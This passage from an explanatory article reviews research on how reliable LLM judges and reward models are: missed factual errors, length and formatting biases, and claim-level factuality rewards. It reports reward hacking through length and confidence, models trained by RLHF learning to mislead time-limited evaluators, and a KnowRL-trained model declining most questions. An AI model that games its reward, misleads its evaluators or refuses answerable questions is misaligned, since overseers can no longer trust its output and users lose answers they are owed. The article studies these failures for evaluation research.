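On average, the judges missed more than half of the quality drops across all kinds of damage. GPT-4-Turbo did best without a reference. The other three judges that scored single answers this way missed 73% to 95% of the factual damage.

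In the first row, GPT-4-Turbo detected 46% of the factual damage, but it also changed its score for 29% of the harmless rewrites, so some of those detections probably reflect unstable scoring. Detailed instructions for scoring single answers made it miss more damage and penalize fewer harmless changes. The instructions seem to have made the judge more lenient without making it much better or worse at distinguishing factual damage from harmless changes. The comparison is rough because the harmless changes came from every kind of prompt.

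The low miss rate with a reference also makes the judge look better than it is. The reference was the original answer, which GPT-4-Turbo had edited to make the altered one, so the judge only had to spot the difference between two nearly identical texts. A real answer differs from any reference in many harmless ways. With a reference, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewrites.

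Some judges named the error in their explanation but kept the score the same. To count these cases, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check the explanations behind unchanged scores for any reported mistake. Counting these cases as detections improved the judges' results only slightly, and some of the mistakes that GPT-3.5-Turbo found may not have been the planted ones. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one also helped only a little. The judges therefore probably missed most of the planted errors because they did not detect them, and only a few because they excused the error or the scale was too coarse.

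Judges have improved since. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested gpt-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 1,621 responses that people had checked for contradictions of known facts. In some of them, another model had planted a single error. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faulty responses a judge flags and the share of sound ones it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. Without any source to check against, gpt-6-sol reached 81.6%, compared with about 58% calculated from the first row of the FBI table.

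The newer task was easier in one way. The judge only had to say whether a response contained one named type of error, so the response's other qualities could not offset the error and no rating scale could obscure it. Even so, on the data with planted errors, all six models compared did 12 to 18 points worse on contradictions, such as a wrong name, than on invented or exaggerated claims. The errors about Dallmeer's medal and publication date are contradictions.

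### Errors that only the source reveals

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a chatbot the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot. The reply was cautious, and nothing in its wording revealed the error.

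Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how much a judge depends on such material. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, in which people have marked the errors. They gave the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a list of error types and told it to report every error it found. The researchers ran it three times on each answer and counted anything it reported in at least one run. Only the source changed between tests, and the instruction stayed the same.

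| What the judge saw besides the answer | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The passages behind the answer | 92.3% | 7.5 |
| Passages from a different question | 76.1% | 20.9 |

The false-alarm figure for the judge without a source comes from 100 error-free answers, and the other two figures come from a smaller set. The gaps between the figures are large enough that the difference in sample size probably matters little.

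Without a source, this judge made about twelve complaints about an answer in which people had found no errors, whereas the judges in FBI mostly approved damaged answers. The instruction probably explains much of the difference, since asking for a score encourages approval and asking for a list of errors encourages complaints. Pooling three runs adds more complaints. Anyone acting on the judge's reports would mostly be looking for errors that did not exist, though a developer who saw only the 60.7% might think the judge half-useful.

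The last row shows that the judge found more errors when given unrelated passages than when given no source at all, even though such passages cannot show that an answer is wrong. Kumar and colleagues explain that the judge flagged more of the text, and some of the extra text it flagged happened to contain real errors. An unrelated document supports hardly any of an answer's claims, so a judge looking for unsupported claims will find them throughout the answer.

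A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the judge recognises a share *e* of the errors for a good reason, and flags anything else with probability *r* for no good reason. Then

> share of errors found = e + (1 − e) × r

If *e* is 0.38 and *r* is 0.365, the judge finds 61% of the errors, as it did without a source. Unrelated passages raised false alarms by 69%. If *r* rises by the same proportion, to about 0.62, the judge finds 76% of the errors with *e* unchanged. This fit proves nothing, because it matches two results with two unknowns, but it shows that the judge could find more errors without new evidence. The true passages instead cut false alarms by 40%. That would lower *r* to 0.22, so *e* would have to be about 0.90 for the judge to find 92.3% of the errors.

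The percentage of errors found depends on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the errors people had marked. In the main method, a small language model decided whether a complaint identified a marked error. Another model agreed with most of these matches, but no person checked them. A stricter method compared the text the judge quoted with the text people had marked, and it gave a very different result on a larger sample of 400 answers. The judge found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it, because it quoted so much of each answer that it was almost certain to include the marked text.

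Two other tests avoid the matching problem and support the same conclusion. On 1,100 claims that people had already labelled, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Their prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. Under RAGTruth's own scoring rules, the best judge without the source did worse than the weakest judge with it. For errors of this kind, a developer would gain more from attaching the source than from paying for a better judge.

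The researchers also gave the judge without a source a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors found fell from 64.8% to 29.9%. The marked errors contradicted the source but usually not the rest of the answer. Participants in Friedman and colleagues' study could sometimes catch a wrong conclusion by comparing it with the analysis above it, but a judge cannot catch the error about Dallmeer's medal that way.

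The judge needed only a small part of the source. In a separate test on 166 answers, it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and still caught 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, though false alarms rose slightly. Claim-by-claim verifiers also work from selected evidence when they search for support for each claim. Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's performance by two to five percentage points.

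### When a reference misleads the judge

Many evaluation tests already come with a reference answer, which is easier to supply than a source. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on news summaries. Their judge had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% when given only the summary being judged and 76.9% when also given the article. When given a person's summary of the article instead, it scored 55.2%, slightly worse than with only the summary being judged.

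A good summary leaves out most of the article, so the reference summary often lacked information that was correct. When a sentence in the machine's summary included something the reference left out, the judge called it unsupported even if the article confirmed it. The judge wrongly flagged 85% of the correct sentences when it had only the reference, 31% when it had only the article, and 70% when it had both. The researchers suspect that it relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, but they did not test this.

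On short questions with one correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 91.9% with the reference, 85.2% with the source and 64.5% with neither. But a biography is more like the news summary. If a reference biography of Dallmeer left out her father, the judge would doubt the claim that he was a harbour pilot, which is true in the example, as readily as the false claim about the gold medal.

False complaints can make answers worse when a developer sends them back to the model. In another experiment, a small open model answered short questions and revised its answers after reading the judge's complaints. The share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73% when the judge had not seen the source, and rose to 78% when it had. Telling the model to revise, without any complaints, lowered the share to 74%, so most of the drop may have come from revising at all. On a test of whether models follow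 detailed instructions, the complaints clearly made the responses worse. After reading complaints from a judge that saw the responses but not the instructions, the model broke 331 requirements it had already met and fixed 90 it had missed.

The study covers one main judge and seven public collections. The researchers wrote down numerical predictions before most of the runs, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets, and most of the predictions derived from their theory failed. The contrast between judges with and without a source held up much better than the predictions of its exact size.

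### How many false statements, and where

A judge that has no source might still notice that something is wrong if an answer has many false statements, or if they come early. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested something similar in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer short factual questions, then asked other models whether each answer was correct, with or without showing them the *reasoning chain*, the step-by-step text that some models write before answering.

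They then inserted four statements unrelated to the question, such as the fact that the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun. In further versions, they made one or all of the four false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They put the statements at the start or end of the chain and did not change the answer. About 45% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Accepted with the original chain | Four true statements (start / end) | One of the four false (start / end) | All four false (start / end) |
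|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% / 86.0% | 58.8% / 82.2% | 47.6% / 76.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% / 88.8% | 73.2% / 87.8% | 71.6% / 81.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% / 95.4% | 95.0% / 96.4% | 95.2% / 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% / 39.2% | 13.4% / 35.8% | 23.4% / 36.2% |

The number of false statements had no consistent effect across judges. The Qwen models accepted fewer answers as more of the statements became false. GPT-4o accepted fewer answers when one statement at the start was false but more when all four were. Tu and colleagues suggest that the type of error may matter as well as the number.

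Position had a clearer effect. In every version, all six judges accepted fewer answers when the statements came at the start. Tu and colleagues compare this to a reader who loses trust in an argument that begins badly but is more forgiving of a mistake at the end.

Four true but irrelevant statements at the start lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 30 percentage points, even though the answer itself had not changed. Making the statements false changed the rate by only about five more points in either direction, so irrelevance mattered more than falsehood. GPT-4o's judgements also became worse. It accepted only 18.4% of the answers when 45% were correct, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones.

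The experiment can't show how a judge would react to a second or third wrong date in Dallmeer's biography, because it used reasoning chains attached to answers a few words long rather than factual prose. The inserted statements were also absurdly out of place, while the false claims in a biography are about its subject and resemble the true ones around them. If judges did pay most attention to the opening of a factual answer, they would pay less attention to the parts more likely to contain errors, because Zhao and colleagues found that the first sentence is usually the most accurate.

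Tu and colleagues also report a result that may apply more widely. In a set where only 23% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of them when it saw the answer alone and 88% when it also saw the unaltered reasoning. With the reasoning added, Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19%. Apparently, weaker judges took fluent supporting text as a sign that the answer was right, while a stronger one used it to find mistakes.

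### Do judges favour longer answers?

The evidence on whether automated judges prefer longer answers is divided. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five models judge 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, almost three times as long but with no new facts, so an impartial judge should call a tie. Soumik measured preference for the longer answer as the share of pairs in which the judge chose it minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the longer.

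The judges Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured longer answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter answers (−0.12). Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless it called nearly all the other pairs ties. The preferences of Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to dismiss as chance.

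Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was cut off at about 40% of its full length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The three that favour length can therefore recognise missing content, but they also reward elaboration that adds nothing. Formatting influenced the judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, and on a sample of 30 such pairs they chose the formatted answer far more often than two human annotators did.

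Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no preference for length when models graded exam answers against an official marking standard. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each run at three levels of reasoning, answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. For a given question, longer answers got higher marks, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. But Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, about 520 characters to 230, and earned almost the same average mark, 0.868 out of 1 compared with 0.875.

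Lin concludes that among answers to the same question, length is a proxy for completeness, because an answer that covers more of the required points is usually longer. Graders who rewarded length itself would have given Sonnet the higher average. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because all the long answers came from one family of models and all the short ones from another. If Luna's answers were better in substance, a modest preference for length could have offset that advantage without showing in the averages. No human examiner marked the answers, so there is no independent measure of their quality.

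The judges in the two studies had different tasks, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Soumik's judges chose between two texts with the same content, so surface features could decide the choice. Lin's judges awarded points for particular content and usually had an official answer to compare with. Grading hardly changed when Lin removed the scoring criteria but kept the official answer. When Lin removed both, the judges agreed with each other much less and their marks rose by 0.074 on average. Lin does not report whether the judges then preferred longer answers.

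Most long chatbot answers have no official answer to check them against, and the results from the most similar part of Lin's exam, the essays, are not encouraging. The judges' marks for the six writers' essays all fell within 0.04 of one another, whether the judges had a detailed marking scheme or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart, and Lin notes that only human graders could settle which.

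## What happens when ratings of long answers are used for training

When a rater misses an error, she scores the answer too high. Developers then train models on her ratings, so her mistake also affects answers she never saw.

### From one comparison to many answers

Suppose a rater compares two biographies of Dallmeer. The first is the answer discussed earlier, with twenty claims, including the wrong year and the wrong medal. The second makes ten claims, all true, and mentions no honours. She misses both errors and picks the first because it tells her more. The record contains only her preference for the first biography over the second.

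A reward model learns from thousands of such records. The Bradley–Terry method, which Arena also uses for its ranking, turns the difference between two of its scores *R* into a prediction:

> probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

In the earlier example, the scores of 2.1 and 1.4 give the longer biography a predicted 67% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, which raises the scores of answers that share features with the winners. If raters miss false claims, those claims do not distinguish winners from losers, but length, exact dates and honours may well do so, and the reward model can detect these in any text.

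The language model then writes about other people, and each update makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. If biographies that mention medals score higher, it will mention medals more often, including for scientists it has little information about. Some developers instead use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

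### Length in the reward and in the answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested these steps on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open questions, Stack contains votes from technical forums, and RLCD contains automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies. In all three, longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones. The reward models magnified this tendency, and their scores correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

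Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage removed the correlation with length. But the reward model then predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% before and 50% for guessing. Most of what it had learned about people's preferences seems to have been tied to length.

They then used the reward models to train small Llama models. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped the answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained models with a substitute reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target.

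| Preference data | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before this training. Language models judged the comparisons and may have favoured length themselves. But length alone was not enough to win, since the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the comparisons. The researchers suspect that the length-only reward did better because training also penalises a model for moving too far from its original way of writing. That would discourage repetition and make descriptive detail the easier way to lengthen an answer.

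The study used small models from 2023, but the problem is still common. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way models raise their reward without improving.

### What the additional text contains

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on ratings of its own answers wrote longer biographies, and that most of the added claims were unsupported. The model, a version of Llama-2 70B trained on 3,200 human-written answers, scored its answers for how well they followed instructions, and the best and worst were paired for DPO. After this training, it beat its earlier version in 72.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Its biographies grew by 22%, with supported claims rising from 21.1 to 24.6 per biography and unsupported ones from 26.8 to 35.0, so only about 30% of the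 added claims had support.

This training used ratings from a model, not from people. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained on human preferences, made even more unsupported claims, 43.6 per biography, and beat the newly trained model in 66.2% of comparisons. Meta's training differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence, but it suggests that training on human ratings has a similar effect.

Better raters might not solve the problem on their own. In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on pairs of answers in which the more accurate one usually won. The winners came from a model that could search for information, and the losers from the same model without search. Factual precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. The researchers think the winning answers contained facts the model had never learned, so training taught it to write that kind of fact whether or not it had the information.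 When they instead ranked the model's own answers by factual precision and trained on those pairs, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

Training can also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a few minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the share of incorrect answers they approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on a reading task and 18.3 on a programming task, although the models' answers were correct only slightly more often than before.

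### Attempts to remove the preference for length

Not all newer reward models favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer, and a wordier version of the correct answer, which averaged about 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model with no preference for length should choose each correct version over the wrong answer equally often.

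The oldest of the five models usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models showed the opposite pattern and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct both faults inside the reward model. They recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, for wordy and for concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *p* that represents wordiness. Before the model calculates its score from the activations *h*, the correction removes their component in that direction:

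> h′ = h − (p · h) p

After the correction, the correlation between score and length on a varied set of other prompts fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest model. In one of the newer models, which had penalised length, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as intended. The reward models' average accuracy in picking the better answer barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The test works in mathematics because padding a correct answer leaves it correct. A longer biography usually makes new claims, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. The correction also targets only one feature at a time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models have been found to exploit, including the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks. All five of Fein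 and colleagues' models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) suppressed one such preference, for length, and left the others. They trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens of the answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated in the preference data, so a model that can no longer gain reward from one will use another instead.

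They also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preferences of this kind. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it elsewhere. Most of this evidence comes from running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The researchers recommend also using the reward model to train a model or to pick the best of many answers, then checking the results for length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

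### Rewards based on single claims

A reward model with no preference for length would still give full credit to the claim that Dallmeer won a gold medal. Claim-level rewards address this by checking the claims before training.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the procedure. The researchers sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people from a language model and scored each biography's factual precision with the automatic version of FActScore. They then compared every pair of biographies of the same person, 45 pairs per person, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred and dropped ties. This gave them up to 13,320 pairs without human labels, which they used to train the model with DPO. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, human checking would have cost almost $12,000.

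A second version scored claims using the model's consistency instead of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a language model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed. This method works for any subject, but a mistake gets a perfect score if the model repeats it all 20 times.

Training on factuality reduced the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions compared with Llama-2-Chat. Only the version that used Wikipedia produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones on both tasks. The FActScore procedure both supplied the training scores and measured the results, so the improvement may partly reflect the procedure's quirks.

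Tian and colleagues trained only for factuality. In the FLAME experiments, Lin and colleagues tested how this affects helpfulness, and then combined factuality pairs with ordinary ones. They used the factuality pairs only for requests that need facts and dropped any pair whose two answers differed widely in helpfulness. The win rates below are against the model with ordinary training.

| Pairs used for training | Win rate | Factual precision of biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Change in length |
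|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | – |
| Ordinary preferences | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | +22% |
| Factuality only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | −5% |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | +14% |

Factuality training alone gave the most accurate biographies but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Using both kinds of pairs kept the helpfulness and brought precision back to where it had started. The full FLAME method also changed the earlier training stage so that the model learned factual answers from its own text instead of human-written answers. Precision then reached 47.9%, with 25.9 supported and 28.5 unsupported claims, and the win rate was 51.2%. The model achieved this partly by writing less about obscure people.

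Training on pairs of whole answers still rewards the winner's errors. If Dallmeer's biography is preferred to one with five false claims, DPO makes its false claim about a gold medal more likely, along with the rest of the text. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling each sentence and training only on the correct sentences of the winner and the incorrect sentences of the loser.

### How well the gains hold up

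*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, is an independent attempt to reproduce FLAME and four other methods. Like FLAME, FactAlign trains on fixed data; its labels are for single sentences. FactGRPO rewards answers during training for their supported claims. KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions with known answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and scored 490 biographies with VeriScore.

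| Training | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies were about three words long. None of the other methods improved precision, and KnowRL made it significantly worse.

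This is a hard test of the methods, because the researchers used small add-on modules instead of retraining the whole model and trained each method only once. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of its published number of steps, so their result can't rule out the gain its developers reported, a rise in precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%. The team also compared FactAlign's published model with its starting point and did find a gain, with unsupported claims falling from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported claims rising from 30.5 to 32.4.

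FLAME's results partly held up when the team rebuilt it at its original size. It was again more accurate than ordinary training, but by 2.6 points on biographies instead of the published 5.6, and it won 37.7% of the helpfulness comparisons instead of 51.2%. The cause of the differences is unclear because the team used a newer judge and had to replace reward models that the developers never released.

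### How much a false claim should cost

Any reward based on claims must settle how many true claims make up for a false one. The simplest form states this openly:

> reward = true claims − λ × false claims

An answer with ten true claims and no false ones earns 10. An answer with 38 true claims and two false ones earns 38 − 2λ. The short answer earns more only if

> 10 > 38 − 2λ, which means λ > 14

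Under this reward, a doubtful claim is worth including if its chance of being false is below 1 ÷ (1 + λ). That threshold is one in two when λ is 1 and one in fifteen when λ is 14.

The developer who writes the reward chooses λ, but the harm falls on the reader and depends on what she wants the answer for. A λ of 14 is probably too high for a question asked out of casual curiosity and far too low for one about a drug dose. A developer could set different values for different kinds of question, but would need a reliable way to tell the kinds apart.

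When the reward comes from overall ratings, the raters set λ without meaning to. In the earlier example, a rater deducts 9 points for a false claim and adds 1 for a true one, but she notices only 12% of the false claims and counts the rest as true. On average, a false claim changes her rating by 0.12 × (−9) + 0.88 × 1 = −0.2 points. She wants a λ of 9, but training on her ratings gives a λ of 0.2. She would have to deduct more than 124 points for each false claim she noticed to prefer the ten true claims to the longer answer.

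Factual precision has the opposite fault. It ranks the short answer (100%) above the long one (95%), but adding a claim raises the expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already there, which favours the one-sentence answers described earlier. The developers of FactGRPO tried to avoid this. As *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* explains, the main part of their reward is

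> supported claims ÷ (1 + all claims)

The ten true claims now score 10 ÷ 11 = 0.909, and the long answer scores 38 ÷ 41 = 0.927. A third false claim would lower the long answer's score to 0.902, below that of the ten true claims. This reward is much stricter than F1@K, under which the long answer could contain nineteen false claims and still score higher. The full reward can also include terms for detail and relevance.

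*Only Say What You Know* compares its own method with a reward like FactGRPO's and with an all-or-nothing reward, which penalises an answer if the evidence contradicts any part of it. Adding a claim that might be contradicted can only lower the expected all-or-nothing reward, so something else in the training must stop the answers from getting shorter.

KnowRL shows how reward values can push a model toward declining to answer. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. In four of the reproduction team's training runs, the model declined at least 97% of the time. The developers' published model was less extreme, but it still declined 93% of 500 difficult short questions, up from 10% for its starting model.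 Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Costs and mistakes of the verifier

FactGRPO used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. At around 27 claims per answer, one pass through the 3,706 prompts the reproduction team recovered would require checking about 400,000 claims. At the prices Zhao and colleagues measured, this would cost about $1,000 with BAFE and $7,300 with SAFE. BAFE would need 74 days to check the answers one after another, so the checks have to run in parallel. With DPO, the checks can be spread out because they can finish before training starts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids web searches during training by preparing a checklist of facts in advance and using a trained model to score truthfulness.

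Training also passes on the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier accepts the gold medal, the reward treats it as a true claim, just as an inattentive rater would. Wrongly rejected claims matter more as λ rises. If the verifier rejects a share *a* of true claims, the expected reward for a true claim is

> (1 − a) − λa

With λ = 14, this is positive only if *a* is below 1/15. If *a* is higher, adding even a claim that is certainly true lowers the expected reward, so an empty answer has the highest expected reward.

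VeriScore probably rejects more true claims than that. Two of the reproduction's researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's ratings. Among the claims on which they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. These rates imply that VeriScore rejects roughly 15% of the supportable claims in the untrained model's answers to general factual requests and 32% in its biographies. The highest workable λ would then be about 6 for general requests and 2 for biographies. These estimates are rough because the sample combined claims from several models and left out those on which the researchers disagreed.

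The choice of evidence also affects the reward. When the team checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. A model trained on such a reward would learn to leave out true facts that Wikipedia does not mention. It could also learn to add true but irrelevant ones. For every method except FAITH, whose biographies were too short, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained supported claims unrelated to the request. FactGRPO's reward tended to rise with the number of these claims, even in the version that included a relevance score.
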